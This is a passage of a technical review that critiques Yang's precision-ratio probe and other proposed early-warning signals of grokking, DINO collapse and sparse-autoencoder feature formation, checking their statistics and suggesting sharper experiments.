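The power law misses by 26% at a weight decay of 0.2 and by 16% at 0.7, although Yang describes the fit as accurate to within about 10% at every strength. Individual runs at those two strengths varied by about 30%, so the errors are not alarming. The power law fits much better than the one alternative Yang tried, an exponential, which predicts only 88,238 steps at a weight decay of 0.1.

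The runs without weight decay were too short to show that a network needs weight decay to escape. Yang stopped them at 50,000 steps, and none of the three runs with a weight decay of 0.1 had grokked by then either. Those runs took nearly three times that long on average. Under the fitted law, a 50,000-step run cannot distinguish zero weight decay from any value below about 0.25.

A long delay before grokking can look like a failure to grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of a network's weights at a chosen multiple of the size at which it normally groks. In the range they fitted, the delay grew exponentially with that multiple, so holding the weights 10% above the usual size roughly doubled it. Networks with larger weights still grokked, but a short run would have ended before they did. Without weight decay, nothing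 steadily shrinks the weights, so a very long delay could explain Yang's three runs.

Another possible explanation is that the networks stopped learning because of rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay. Once a network has memorised its training pairs, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its output scores, without changing any answer. Eventually the correct answer's score is about 17 above the others, and the usual 32-bit arithmetic then rounds away the other answers' contributions. The loss becomes exactly zero, and the gradient from the correct answer vanishes.

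Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids this rounding. Networks that had been stuck then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights were growing, so weight decay is not strictly necessary for grokking. Rerunning Yang's zero-decay networks with the new formula for at least 200,000 steps would show whether either explanation is right.

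The theory does not clearly predict an endless plateau. In the version of the pitchfork equation that Yang considers the best match for grokking, the centres separate at a rate of β − β_c plus a term proportional to weight decay. With zero weight decay, the β − β_c term remains, so escape may be slow but should still happen.

### Whether step 100 gives a forecast

Yang claims that the ratio at step 100 and the weight decay together predict roughly when a network will grok, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy changes. Yang gives the log ratio at that step as +3, but the values listed for one seed give +2.2. The demonstration page more cautiously calls this an early empirical forecast and the power law an empirical fit.

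The fitted law's only input is weight decay, so it gives the same prediction at step 0, without a probe, as at step 100. Yang also fitted it to the same runs it is supposed to forecast. A fair test would fix the formula first and then use it to predict new runs.

Yang's results in other settings suggest how such a test might turn out. The law gives about 9,050 steps for every run with a weight decay of 1.0, but the networks trained on half the pairs took 1,250, so the forecast would have been about seven times too long.

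Other researchers have found different exponents. In Yang's fit, halving the weight decay multiplies the delay by 2.3. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(weight decay), so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. A regression on 297 grokked runs in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives an exponent of −0.64, so halving the weight decay multiplies the delay by 1.6. In that regression, the share of the data used for training had a steeper effect than weight decay.

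The step size also affects the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports runs modulo 97 with weight decay fixed at 1.0. Each time the step size was cut by half or slightly more, the delay grew by a factor of 2.1 to 6.8. A forecast based on weight decay alone will therefore fail when other settings change.

A law of this form is also weak evidence about how concepts develop. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the inverse relation in linear models, where the delay comes from weight decay slowly removing a part of the weights that has no effect on the training examples. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* likewise attributes the relation to shrinking weights. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) concludes that networks with fixed features and networks that learn new ones share the same scaling. Yang's sweep is good evidence that weight decay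 controls the delay, but it does not show that the delay is an escape from the probe's unstable state.

No one appears to have independently replicated Yang's experiments or published a reply. Yang has released the code, and the grokking networks are small enough to retrain with little compute, so it would be feasible to run the harder test described earlier, using settings where only some seeds grok.

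### Disturbing DINO during training

Yang also proposes the ratio as a general warning that training is going wrong, and tests this by disrupting DINO. DINO guards against collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same output, by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs (centring), making those outputs more decisive (sharpening), and updating the teacher slowly. Yang removed each safeguard in turn in runs of 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. In a fourth test, Yang cut the batch size, the number of images per training step, from 256 to 32.

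Removing centring or the slow teacher caused collapse from the start, leaving no time for a warning. The other two runs changed more gradually. Cluster accuracy here measures how well clusters of activations match the image classes.

| Run | Log ratio differs from the normal run by 0.5 | Cluster accuracy at epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | n/a | About 55% |
| No sharpening | Epoch 2 | About 25% |
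| Small batches | Epoch 2 | About 70% |

Cluster accuracy did not clearly diverge from the normal run until about epoch 10, so the ratio appeared to give eight epochs of warning. But one disturbance made the encoder much worse and the other made it better. Yang presents this as evidence that the ratio tracks the geometry of the activations rather than how well training is going. That description is fair, but it means the ratio has limited practical value, because an engineer who stopped training at the warning would have discarded the best of the three encoders.

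The small-batch result also has a simpler explanation. Batches of 32 give eight times as many training steps per epoch, so by epoch 2 the network had taken about 3,100 steps instead of 390. If the probe also learned at every step, its β received eight times as many updates. Comparing the runs at the same number of steps would show how much of the difference came from the disturbance.

Yang trained one network per condition and chose both thresholds after seeing the results. A single normal run can't show how much normal runs differ from each other. In the grokking experiments, the final log ratio varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in most settings. Those experiments used a different kind of network, but they suggest that a gap of 0.5 may be ordinary variation. Yang acknowledges these limits and calls for runs with many seeds to measure the false-alarm rate.

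A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Yang trained DINO normally on CIFAR-100 for two epochs, saved a checkpoint, and started a run from it for each disturbance. One batch after Yang removed the slow teacher, the log ratio rose from 6.22 to 8.12. It then swung widely and reached 10.7 within 50 batches.

This fast, large response came from the network. The probe's log β can change by only about 0.01 per batch, so nearly all of the jump of 1.90 must have come from the largest variance, which grew almost sevenfold. An alarm on the largest variance alone would have caught the jump. An alarm on the training loss probably would have too, since the loss swung between 6.93 and 0.16 over the same period. Even if the loss is uninterpretable here, as Yang says, swings of that size are enough to tell an engineer that something is wrong.

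The loss was less informative after the switch to small batches. After 25 batches, the log ratio was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in the normal run. The loss was 6.869, compared with 6.809, a difference Yang considers within normal noise. This is the best evidence that the ratio can show something the loss does not, although it comes from only one pair of runs.

Early warning would be valuable if it proved reliable. When Yang restored the normal settings after ten epochs of disturbance, the encoders trained without sharpening or with small batches largely returned to normal, but those trained without centring or without the slow teacher did not recover within the remaining eight epochs.

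### Why language models show no crossing

In Pythia-160M, the probe starts above its threshold for a different reason than in the image encoders. Yang reports that the largest variance in a ResNet trained on CIFAR is typically 5 to 20 times the average. If that also holds before training, a largest variance of 600 means the activations are large in every direction. In Pythia's sixth layer, the largest variance is about 160 but the average is about 0.4, so the activations are small in most directions and much larger along one.

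Yang attributes the stretching to the structure of language models, arguing that it comes from the uneven frequencies of words and is present before training. Measurements of Pythia-160M by Delisle and Tan suggest that some of it is, but that most develops during training. In the sixth layer of three untrained copies, the widest axis held about 4% of the variance, roughly 30 times the average for an axis, compared with 92% in the trained model.

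The main cause is the few enormous activation values described earlier. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that in the early and late layers of Pythia models, these values grow quickly during the first 60,000 steps and then decline. They might therefore cause a probe that started below its threshold to cross it. Such a crossing would be misleading, because Delisle and Tan link these values to attention sinks, tokens that absorb attention largely regardless of their meaning.

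The threshold β_c also depends on passage length, so two researchers using different lengths could calculate different values for the same checkpoint. In another of Delisle and Tan's measurements on the same layer, the widest axis held 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The enormous values occur on only a few tokens in each passage, and those tokens are a smaller share of a longer passage.

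One possible remedy is to remove the widest axis before attaching the probe, as Delisle and Tan do before fitting a sparse autoencoder. In their data, the second axis had less than a hundredth of the variance of the first. If the same ratio held in Yang's activations, the largest remaining variance would be a little over 1, and the probe would start well below its threshold. Yang did not try this, and it is unknown whether a crossing would then mark a new concept.

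The sparse autoencoder that Yang used instead starts with low precision and crosses the threshold as it learns. However, the language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the crossing shows only when the autoencoder changed.

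## When the features of a sparse autoencoder acquire their identity

Yang's most detailed evidence comes from the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The language model was already trained and stayed frozen, so the results show when directions appear in an SAE, not when they form in a language model.

They still matter for dating concepts, because many researchers fit dictionaries to checkpoints.

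### Part-of-speech purity

The main SAE has 2,048 features and lets exactly 64 be active on each token, a design called top-K. Yang trained it for 20,000 steps, saved about 55 checkpoints and ran each on the same 50,000 tokens. A program had tagged every token with one of 15 parts of speech.

To score a feature, Yang takes the 100 tokens that activate it most and finds their most common part-of-speech tag. Part-of-speech purity is the share of the 100 tokens with that tag, so a feature with 70 verbs among them has a purity of 0.70. A feature with no preference would score about 0.22, because nouns make up 21% of the text and purity is based on whichever tag is most common among the 100 tokens.

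Purity captures only one kind of meaning. A feature that detects repeated phrases could be easy to interpret and still score low.

Yang then ranked the features by purity at each checkpoint and compared each ranking with the final one using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Training step | Correlation with final purity |
|---|---|
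| 46 | 0.03 |
| 178 | 0.06 |
| 261 | 0.16 |
| 464 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 |

Purity in the first 200 steps therefore barely predicts final purity, but it quickly becomes informative after that. Yang calls this a feature lottery, after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network already contains small subnetworks that could train to full accuracy alone. In Yang's version, the winning features are determined around step 261 instead of at initialisation, and they still have to train together with the rest.

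The next table shows the final purity of features ranked at step 1,000, which is 5% of the way through training. The figures for the top and bottom tenths are averages over three seeds.

| Features | Mean final purity |
|---|---|
| Top tenth at step 1,000 | 0.82 |
| All active features (one seed) | 0.58 |
| Bottom tenth at step 1,000 | 0.47 |
| No preference for any part of speech | 0.22 |

In the seed where features had an average purity of 0.58, the top tenth by early ranking reached 0.80, which is 0.22 higher than picking features at random. The abstract's figure of over 12 times the baseline purity for the top tenth uses a baseline of 1/15, but Yang explains in the appendix why chance purity is 0.22. The top tenth scored 3.7 times chance and about 1.4 times the average feature.

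The correlation also measures only how pure a feature is, so a feature that changed from 80% verbs to 80% nouns would count as perfectly persistent, as Yang acknowledges in a figure caption. Showing that a feature had acquired its identity would require comparing the tokens it responds to.

### How far the pattern holds

The pattern also appeared in a second type of SAE, which penalises the size of feature activities instead of limiting how many can be active. The features in its top tenth early in training ended at 0.64, compared with 0.35 for the bottom tenth and 0.39 for all features. About 1,000 of its 2,048 features were active on each token whatever the strength of the penalty, and this lack of sparsity may explain its lower purity.

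Yang also varied the dictionary size from 256 to 8,192 features, keeping 3% active. The correlation at step 1,000 stayed between 0.26 and 0.41, with no steady trend. Median final purity fell from 0.73 in the smallest dictionary to 0.37 in the largest. Yang attributes this partly to larger dictionaries, which make finer distinctions than 15 tags can capture. But a feature that responds only to animal names still responds only to nouns, so finer distinctions alone would not lower purity. The larger dictionaries must also have had more features that respond to several parts of speech.

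Word frequency, another possible explanation for the correlation, does not account for it. Common words could have produced the correlation because a feature that settled early on "the" would have high purity from then on, as "the" nearly always has the same tag. But Yang divided the features into five groups by how common their top tokens were and still found correlations of 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.51 and 0.42, from rarest to most common.

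### A false correlation from matching

These correlations compare feature 500 at one step with feature 500 at the end. Yang also matched early features one-to-one with the final features whose activation patterns were most similar. This produced a correlation of about 0.30 at step 46, when the features had barely been trained.

The matching creates this correlation by itself. Suppose 40 of a random feature's top 100 tokens are nouns. The algorithm matches it to a final feature that responds to similar tokens, so that final feature will probably respond to many nouns too. The two features then have similar purities, even if the original feature later comes to detect something else.

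Yang's suggested correction, subtracting 0.30, cannot recover the true curve throughout training. At the last step, every feature matches itself and the correlation is 1, so the subtraction would give 0.70. Following features by their position avoids the problem.

The same issue affects Yang's evidence that features "lock" onto their identities. The average similarity between matched activation patterns and the final ones stayed near 0.13 for about 200 steps and reached 0.92 by step 1,212. If each feature had kept nearly the same pattern from then on, its purity should hardly have changed. Yet purity at step 2,154 correlated only 0.49 with final purity. The matching may have paired many features with different ones. A few tokens with very large activations could also dominate the similarity score, whereas purity counts 100 tokens equally.

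### The claimed mechanism

Yang explains the lottery with the theory behind the mixture probe, treating SAE features like the probe's cluster centres. On this account, each feature leaves a shared state once the precision passes its critical value, in a direction that depends on random differences and on its interactions with the other features. It then keeps roughly the same direction.

The evidence for when a sparse autoencoder's features acquire their identity is indirect. Yang plots the precision ratio crossing its threshold but defines the onset as the peak of NC1, so step 261 can only be identified afterward, using labels.

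A more basic problem is that SAE features do not start at a common point. Yang follows the top-K design of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which starts each feature in its own random direction. In 768 dimensions, two such directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the features are far apart before training begins, whereas the mixture analysis concerns centres that coincide. An SAE also minimises reconstruction error, which is not the mixture probe's loss, so the Hessian of that loss does not describe SAE training.

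Even for cluster centres, the theory predicts that they first separate along a single axis, so the threshold alone cannot produce the 2,048 different feature directions that the lottery requires.

### The persistence proposition

Yang supports the last part of the account, that features keep their directions, with a mathematical result. It extends the pitchfork equation from one distance to a vector for each feature:

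dε_k/dt = μ·ε_k − α‖ε_k‖²·ε_k − γ·Σ_{j≠k} (ε_j·ε_k)·ε_j + noise

Here ε_k is feature k's displacement from the shared state, and μ is β − β_c. The first term lengthens ε_k and the second limits its length, but neither changes its direction. The third is an interaction between features, which Yang assumes is weak. Noise changes the direction of ε_k, mostly while ε_k is short.

Let σ be the vector's initial length divided by the noise scale, √(D/μ), where D is the strength of the noise. For d dimensions, Yang's approximation for the cosine between the initial and later directions is

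expected cosine ≈ 1 − (d − 1)/(2σ²)

The proposition assumes only that σ is above 1, but the approximation is positive only if σ² is greater than (d − 1)/2. Yang checked the result in a 10-dimensional simulation, where σ has to exceed 2.1. Yang puts σ at about 5 there, and the correlation between initial and final positions along a fixed direction was 0.95. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, σ would have to exceed 19.6, so the initial signal would have to be about 20 times the noise scale. With σ = 1 in 768 dimensions, the formula gives −382.5, which is impossible for a cosine. Yang does not report σ for the SAE.

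Directions may still persist when σ is small, even though the approximation breaks down. While the vectors are short, the equation without its interaction and length-limiting terms has an exact solution, which gives a cosine of roughly σ/√(σ² + d). In 768 dimensions this is about 0.04 for σ = 1 and 0.59 for σ = 20. The theory therefore predicts some persistence at any noise level, so a positive correlation only weakly supports it. Yang accepts that the theory does not predict the value of 0.41.

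### Simpler explanations

A quantity that changes gradually usually correlates with its own later values. Suppose every feature starts with the same purity, and its purity then changes by a small, independent random amount at each step. The correlation between purity at step t and final purity is the square root of the share of the total variance that has built up by step t. If the changes were the same size throughout, the correlation would be √0.05, or 0.22, at step 1,000 and 0.71 at step 10,000.

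The observed values are higher, but purity probably changes faster early in training. The first 1,000 steps would need to contribute only 17% of the total variance to produce a correlation of 0.41. The right step sizes can reproduce any rising curve, so the curve is not proof of a bifurcation.

Yang tries to rule out a trivial explanation by showing that other early measurements predict final purity poorly. In the top-K SAE, for example, how concentrated a feature's activity is early in training has almost no correlation with its final purity. But this compares two different properties. The relevant test is whether early concentration predicts final concentration, because if it does, persistence is not special to linguistic identity.

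Another possibility is that the starting directions largely decide the outcome. Yang found an average cosine of 0.895 between matched decoder directions at initialisation and at the end of training, equivalent to a turn of about 26 degrees. The simplest explanation is that the directions barely moved. Yang dismisses the similarity, arguing that training regularly rescales the directions to unit length and that a large dictionary always contains a close match. However, rescaling does not turn a vector, and the best match among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.12.

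In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in other SAEs and proposed that these SAEs undergo "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random directions greatly reduce the loss. They tested SAEs whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and others whose encoder or decoder never changed. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting known concepts with individual features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. An SAE can therefore score well even if its features stay close to their random starting directions.

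If this explanation is right, the winners of the lottery may already be determined at step 0, and early purity would fail to show them because the encoder had not yet adapted. Yang's account partly allows for this, since it names random initial differences as one of the things that determine a feature's direction. But the onset would then be only the point at which the winners become visible.

Features may also settle at different times. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, describe slow learning of rarely active features as a general problem for SAEs and propose a method that can compensate for it. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where every SAE recovered mainly the common features when others were much rarer. A shared bifurcation predicts that features begin to specialise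 together, whereas slow learning predicts that rare ones start later. Yang's frequency check cannot distinguish these predictions, because it measures persistence within each frequency group and not when each group settled.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test when the outcome becomes fixed by copying an SAE partway through training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this method on image networks. For an SAE, it would work as follows:

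1. Train one SAE and save copies at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 5,000.
2. Continue training from each copy several times, with the data in a different order each time.
3. Compare the tokens that feature k responds to at the end of each continuation, for every k.

The explanations make different predictions:

| What fixes a feature's identity | Agreement between continuations |
|---|---|
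| Chance at a bifurcation near step 261 | Low for copies made before it, and much higher soon after |
| The random starting direction | Already high for copies made at step 0 |
| Gradual learning | Rises steadily the later the copy is made |

Copies made later in training have less time to diverge, which could make them agree more. Frankle and colleagues checked for this by training every copy for the full number of steps and restarting the learning-rate schedule. This change made no visible difference in the two networks they tested.

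In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled version. They kept the data order the same and slightly changed the weights of one copy, which let them vary the size of the disturbance. Early in training, changing a single weight could send the copies towards different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly.

If features settle early, that would not by itself support Yang's theory, because other networks also settle early. In Frankle and colleagues' larger image networks, the outcome became insensitive to data order somewhere between 1.5% and 20% of the way through training. A stronger test would be to raise the predicted threshold, β_c, by removing the direction of highest variance from Pythia's activations before training the SAE, which would greatly reduce the largest variance. If the threshold controls when features settle, they should then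 settle much later; otherwise, the timing might hardly change.

Repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of Pythia would show whether the lottery depends on anything the language model has learned. It may not, because even random weights keep much of the information about which word is present, and many words have only one usual part of speech. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE features from randomised Pythia models got similar interpretability scores to features from trained ones. However, *SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs from trained Pythia-1B scored higher than those from the untrained model on most tests that use labels. Yang's purity measure also uses labels, so its result is hard to predict.

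### What early ranking could be used for

Early ranking could be useful whatever causes it. At step 1,000, a researcher could use it to choose which features to label or study first. This live prediction with labels would need only the current SAE and some tagged text.

Deleting the low-ranked features would be risky. The bottom tenth still reached an average purity of 0.47, more than twice chance, and some may detect things that parts of speech do not capture. Removing them could also change what the other features come to detect. Since training has to continue with the whole dictionary, early ranking would save labelling effort more than computing time.

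Paulo and Belrose found that many features do not recur in an SAE trained from another seed, so a researcher might also want to know early which ones are likely to. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted this without labels from six measurements of a single finished SAE. Given one feature that recurred in both of two other seeds and one that recurred in neither, their classifier ranked the recurring one higher about 87% of the time, and 85% of the time on the Pythia layer that Yang used. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours, and features with closer neighbours recurred more often.

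Lim and colleagues also checked whether the link between crowding and matches was an artefact of the matching method. They randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries, which preserves its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence with the other. After the rotation, crowding predicted matches no better than chance.

Their results suggest that much remains undecided after 5% of training. Among features that recurred in both of the other seeds or in neither, only 15% recurred in both at 50 million of 1 billion training tokens, compared with 76% at the end. A classifier fitted at 50 million tokens ranked feature pairs correctly only about 70% of the time when applied to the finished SAEs. Because that test used measurements from the end of training, it doesn't show whether early measurements can predict which features will be stable. To show that, researchers would have to measure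 features at 50 million tokens and predict which of those features will recur at 1 billion.

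## Other early signals from activations, weights and the loss landscape

Other researchers have looked for early warnings in how a network's variance is spread, how far apart its classes lie, how its gradients interact, and how the loss behaves around the current weights. They tested most of these signals on grokking, because the long delay before test accuracy jumps leaves time for a warning, and the jump is a clear event to score the warning against.

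### How evenly the variance is spread

Spectral entropy comes from the same covariance matrix as Yang's critical precision, but it uses all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest. If p_k is the share of the total variance along axis k, and there are d axes, then

H = −(Σ_k p_k log p_k) / log d

H is 1 when every axis has the same variance and 0 when one axis has all of it. It needs no labels. In the toy layer of coloured shapes, it changes as follows:

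| What the layer has learned | Variance along the two axes | H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shape | 4.25 and 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Shape and colour | 4.25 and 1.25 | 0.77 |

Entropy (H) changes when the network learns colour, even though the largest eigenvalue does not. But H falls when the network learns the first concept and rises when it learns colour, the second, so an alarm triggered only by a fall would miss colour. Doubling all the activations can set off a false alarm in the precision ratio but leaves H unchanged.

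In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained ten one-layer transformers to add modulo 97, using 20% of the possible pairs. Every 200 steps, they measured the spectral entropy H of the 128 numbers just before the readout. H fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the models grokked, at step 14,360 on average. This is equivalent to going from variance spread equally over 44 axes to variance spread equally over 19.

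The paper treats an entropy of 0.609, the average at grokking, as a critical threshold and reports that all ten runs crossed it before grokking. But one run grokked at 0.654, and since entropy fell steadily, that run must have reached 0.609 afterward.

The reported lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when entropy falls by more than 0.05 over a window of five measurements. The alarm came before grokking in all ten runs, and it could be used during training if the 0.05 threshold were fixed beforehand. On S₅, the task of combining two reorderings of five objects, all ten networks grokked, but the alarm came first in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the window, which covers 1,000 steps, while these networks grokked after about 4,400.

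An MLP without attention gives a clearer counterexample. On addition modulo 41, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The MLP differed from the transformers in which axes gained variance. In the transformers, the average correlation between the main axes and the waves that solve modular addition rose from about 0.1 to 0.6, while in the MLP the best match stayed near 0.05. Entropy does not measure which axes gain variance, and checking whether they match the solution requires the correct answers and some knowledge of that solution.

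The paper also offers a forecast:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

If the entropy H is 0.1 above the threshold, the formula predicts about 5,500 more steps before grokking. The reported error of about 4% is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because it applies to the last step before grokking, when a forecast of "now" would be almost exactly right. For an individual run, the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way. The reported average warning of 12,370 steps counts from the first forecast within 20% of the correct value, but nobody could tell during the run that this forecast was accurate. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, which is close to the average grokking time, so an early forecast can be accurate without containing much information about the particular run. Entropy did predict the remaining time better than the size of the weights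 or the training accuracy, but the comparison left out the obvious alternative, the number of steps already taken.

Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in entropy causes grokking by replacing 10% of each activation with another example's activation during training. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks grokked.

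This mixing was meant to stop the covariance from collapsing, but it doesn't do so directly. If the paired examples are independent, the mixture has a covariance of (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.82 times the original. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so H stays the same. The mixing can affect entropy only by changing what the network learns, and it also makes the task harder, since part of each activation belongs to a different sum. Either effect could cause the delay. Mixing reportedly kept entropy above the threshold, yet all ten networks in the first test still grokked. If so, crossing the threshold isn't necessary for grokking.

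### Distances between labelled classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a simpler measure that uses labels. The inter- to intra-class distance ratio is

ILDR = (mean squared distance between class averages) / (mean squared distance of inputs from their own class average)

In the finished toy layer, ILDR is 16/1.5 ≈ 10.7 with shape labels and 4/4.5 ≈ 0.9 with colour labels. ILDR resembles the reciprocal of NC1, except that it counts the spread within classes in every direction, including those that don't separate the classes.

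Golwala computes ILDR on held-out examples every 100 steps and raises an alarm when it exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold using one preliminary seed and kept it fixed for all the experiments. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking (950 on average). The networks grokked at about step 5,100 on average.

The lead varied much more between tasks. It was 400 steps for one addition run, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for S₅, where the network grokked at step 20,200. The signal is therefore of little use for predicting when grokking will happen.

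Most of these other tests used one seed each, which is too few. On the same multiplication task, seed 42 grokked at step 5,000 in one experiment and step 6,400 in another, and this 1,400-step difference is larger than the average lead.

Golwala also found that the alarm gave no advance warning when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the pairs, and concluded that the classes separate and the network generalises at almost the same time when data are plentiful. But the alarm takes its baseline at step 3,000, and those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so it couldn't have given a useful warning in either run.

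The comparison with the size of the weights has a similar weakness. In the eight multiplication runs, an alarm triggered by a 25% fall in weight size went off 450 steps after grokking on average. A smaller threshold might have given an earlier alarm, and without runs that never grok, the weight and ILDR alarms can't be set to the same false-alarm rate. On S₅, the weight alarm went off 12,600 steps before grokking, nearly as early as the ILDR alarm.

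As with NC1, a researcher who has the labels could track test accuracy instead. In another experiment with five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7% in one run, 32–37% in three and 99% in the other, compared with about 1% for guessing. In the four runs with higher accuracy, an alarm set at 10% accuracy might have come at almost the same time, but the run at 7% suggests that ILDR may give a longer warning in some cases. Measuring ILDR on 1,000 examples every 100 steps also added about 41% to the training time for a small network.

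Golwala changed the optimiser's settings when the alarm went off, with three runs per setting. Multiplying the learning rate by five brought the average grokking step forward from 5,567 to 4,900, while cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to 16,267. With a tenth of the learning rate, only one network grokked within 20,000 steps. These settings affect grokking regardless of the alarm, as the earlier weight decay experiments show. To show that the alarm identifies a special moment, the test would need to make the same changes at other times. Even then, it would not show that ILDR is a cause of grokking, because the experiment doesn't change ILDR directly.

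### Whether the order of two training steps matters

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. On a flat slope, two training steps lead to the same place in either order. On a curved one, the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows, so the order can matter. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses this as a warning signal. (Yongzhong Xu did not work on SAE-Track.) The measurement works as follows:

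1. From the current weights, take a small gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B.
2. Go back to the same weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
3. Divide the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the first steps on A and B.

The result is the commutator defect:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the step size.

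Suppose the loss for a single weight has a curvature of 1 on batch A and 3 on batch B. If both gradients are 1 and η = 0.1, updating on A then B gives a weight that differs by 0.02 from updating on B then A, and the defect is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the gradients shrink to 0.1 but the curvatures stay the same, the defect rises to 20. A large defect may therefore reflect small gradients rather than greater curvature. Gradients shrink when a network memorises its training data, although the curvature often shrinks too.

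The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. It uses only training batches and their correct answers, so it needs no held-out labels. Xu introduced the rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic, where the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. Xu then applied it to two new tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (SCAN) and tracking how deeply a sequence of parentheses is nested (Dyck). Fixing the rule on one task and testing it on others is a better design than most work on early warnings uses.

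The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and never went off in the twelfth. It came first in all 15 of the Dyck runs that grokked. The leads ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps, with the longest in runs that used small learning rates. Xu summarises them with a power law:

lead ≈ C × (grokking step)^α

where α is 1.18 for SCAN, 1.13 for Dyck and 1.27 for modular arithmetic. Because α is above 1, the warning takes up a larger share of training in slower runs, which Xu considers a general property of grokking.

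An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run, regardless of the network, would produce nearly the same power law. It would come before grokking in all 27 runs, including the one that the defect missed. A power law fitted to its lead times in the 11 SCAN runs has α = 1.21 and explains over 98% of the variance. The exponent exceeds 1 because subtracting a fixed number of steps removes a larger share of a short run than of a long one. The defect does respond to the network, since its alarm step varied from 200 to 13,500, but the power law is not evidence that this response is useful.

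The evidence on false alarms is also weaker than it seems. Xu reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, but this count only means that none of those networks grokked. It doesn't show whether the alarm went off. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold growth that is one of the rule's conditions.

The leads also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. Across three Dyck runs at one learning rate, the average lead was 4,700 steps when grokking meant staying at or above 98% test accuracy for three measurements in a row, but 800 steps when it meant first reaching 95%.

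Xu also tried to change the defect directly. Xu pushed the weights once in a direction that increases it and, in a separate intervention, repeatedly added noise at right angles to the gradient. To reduce the defect, Xu first trained a network normally to find the few directions in which its weights mostly moved, then retrained from the same starting point, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay along those directions.

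| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked | Steps 9,500–17,500 | About step 2,900 |
| One large push | No effect | Did not grok | About step 1,500 |
| Repeated noise | No effect | About step 8,500 | About 40% faster |
| Gradient restricted | Did not grok | About step 28,500 | About step 4,500 |

The speed-up on Dyck is consistent with a causal role for the defect, but increasing the defect had no effect in modular arithmetic. Xu says the noise made grokking on SCAN about 32% faster than in the fastest normal run, but 8,500 is only 11% below 9,500. Restricting the gradient slowed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, and Xu concludes that motion outside the main directions is necessary. However, discarding part of every update would probably slow learning whichever part was removed, so a stronger test would compare this with removing a random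 part of the gradient of equal size.

Other signals from the weights are less consistent. Xu measured the share of the weights' movement so far that lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on Dyck, but was still rising after grokking on SCAN.

### How far a disturbance in the gradients spreads

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, borrows a method from the physics of earthquakes and avalanches. Each weight is a node in a random graph and starts with its own gradient. Any node whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of it to its neighbours. This may push some of them over the same limit, so that they pass gradient on too. The size of the avalanche is the number of times a node passes gradient on.

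Wang repeats the measurement in networks of eight sizes and fits

largest avalanche ∝ N^D

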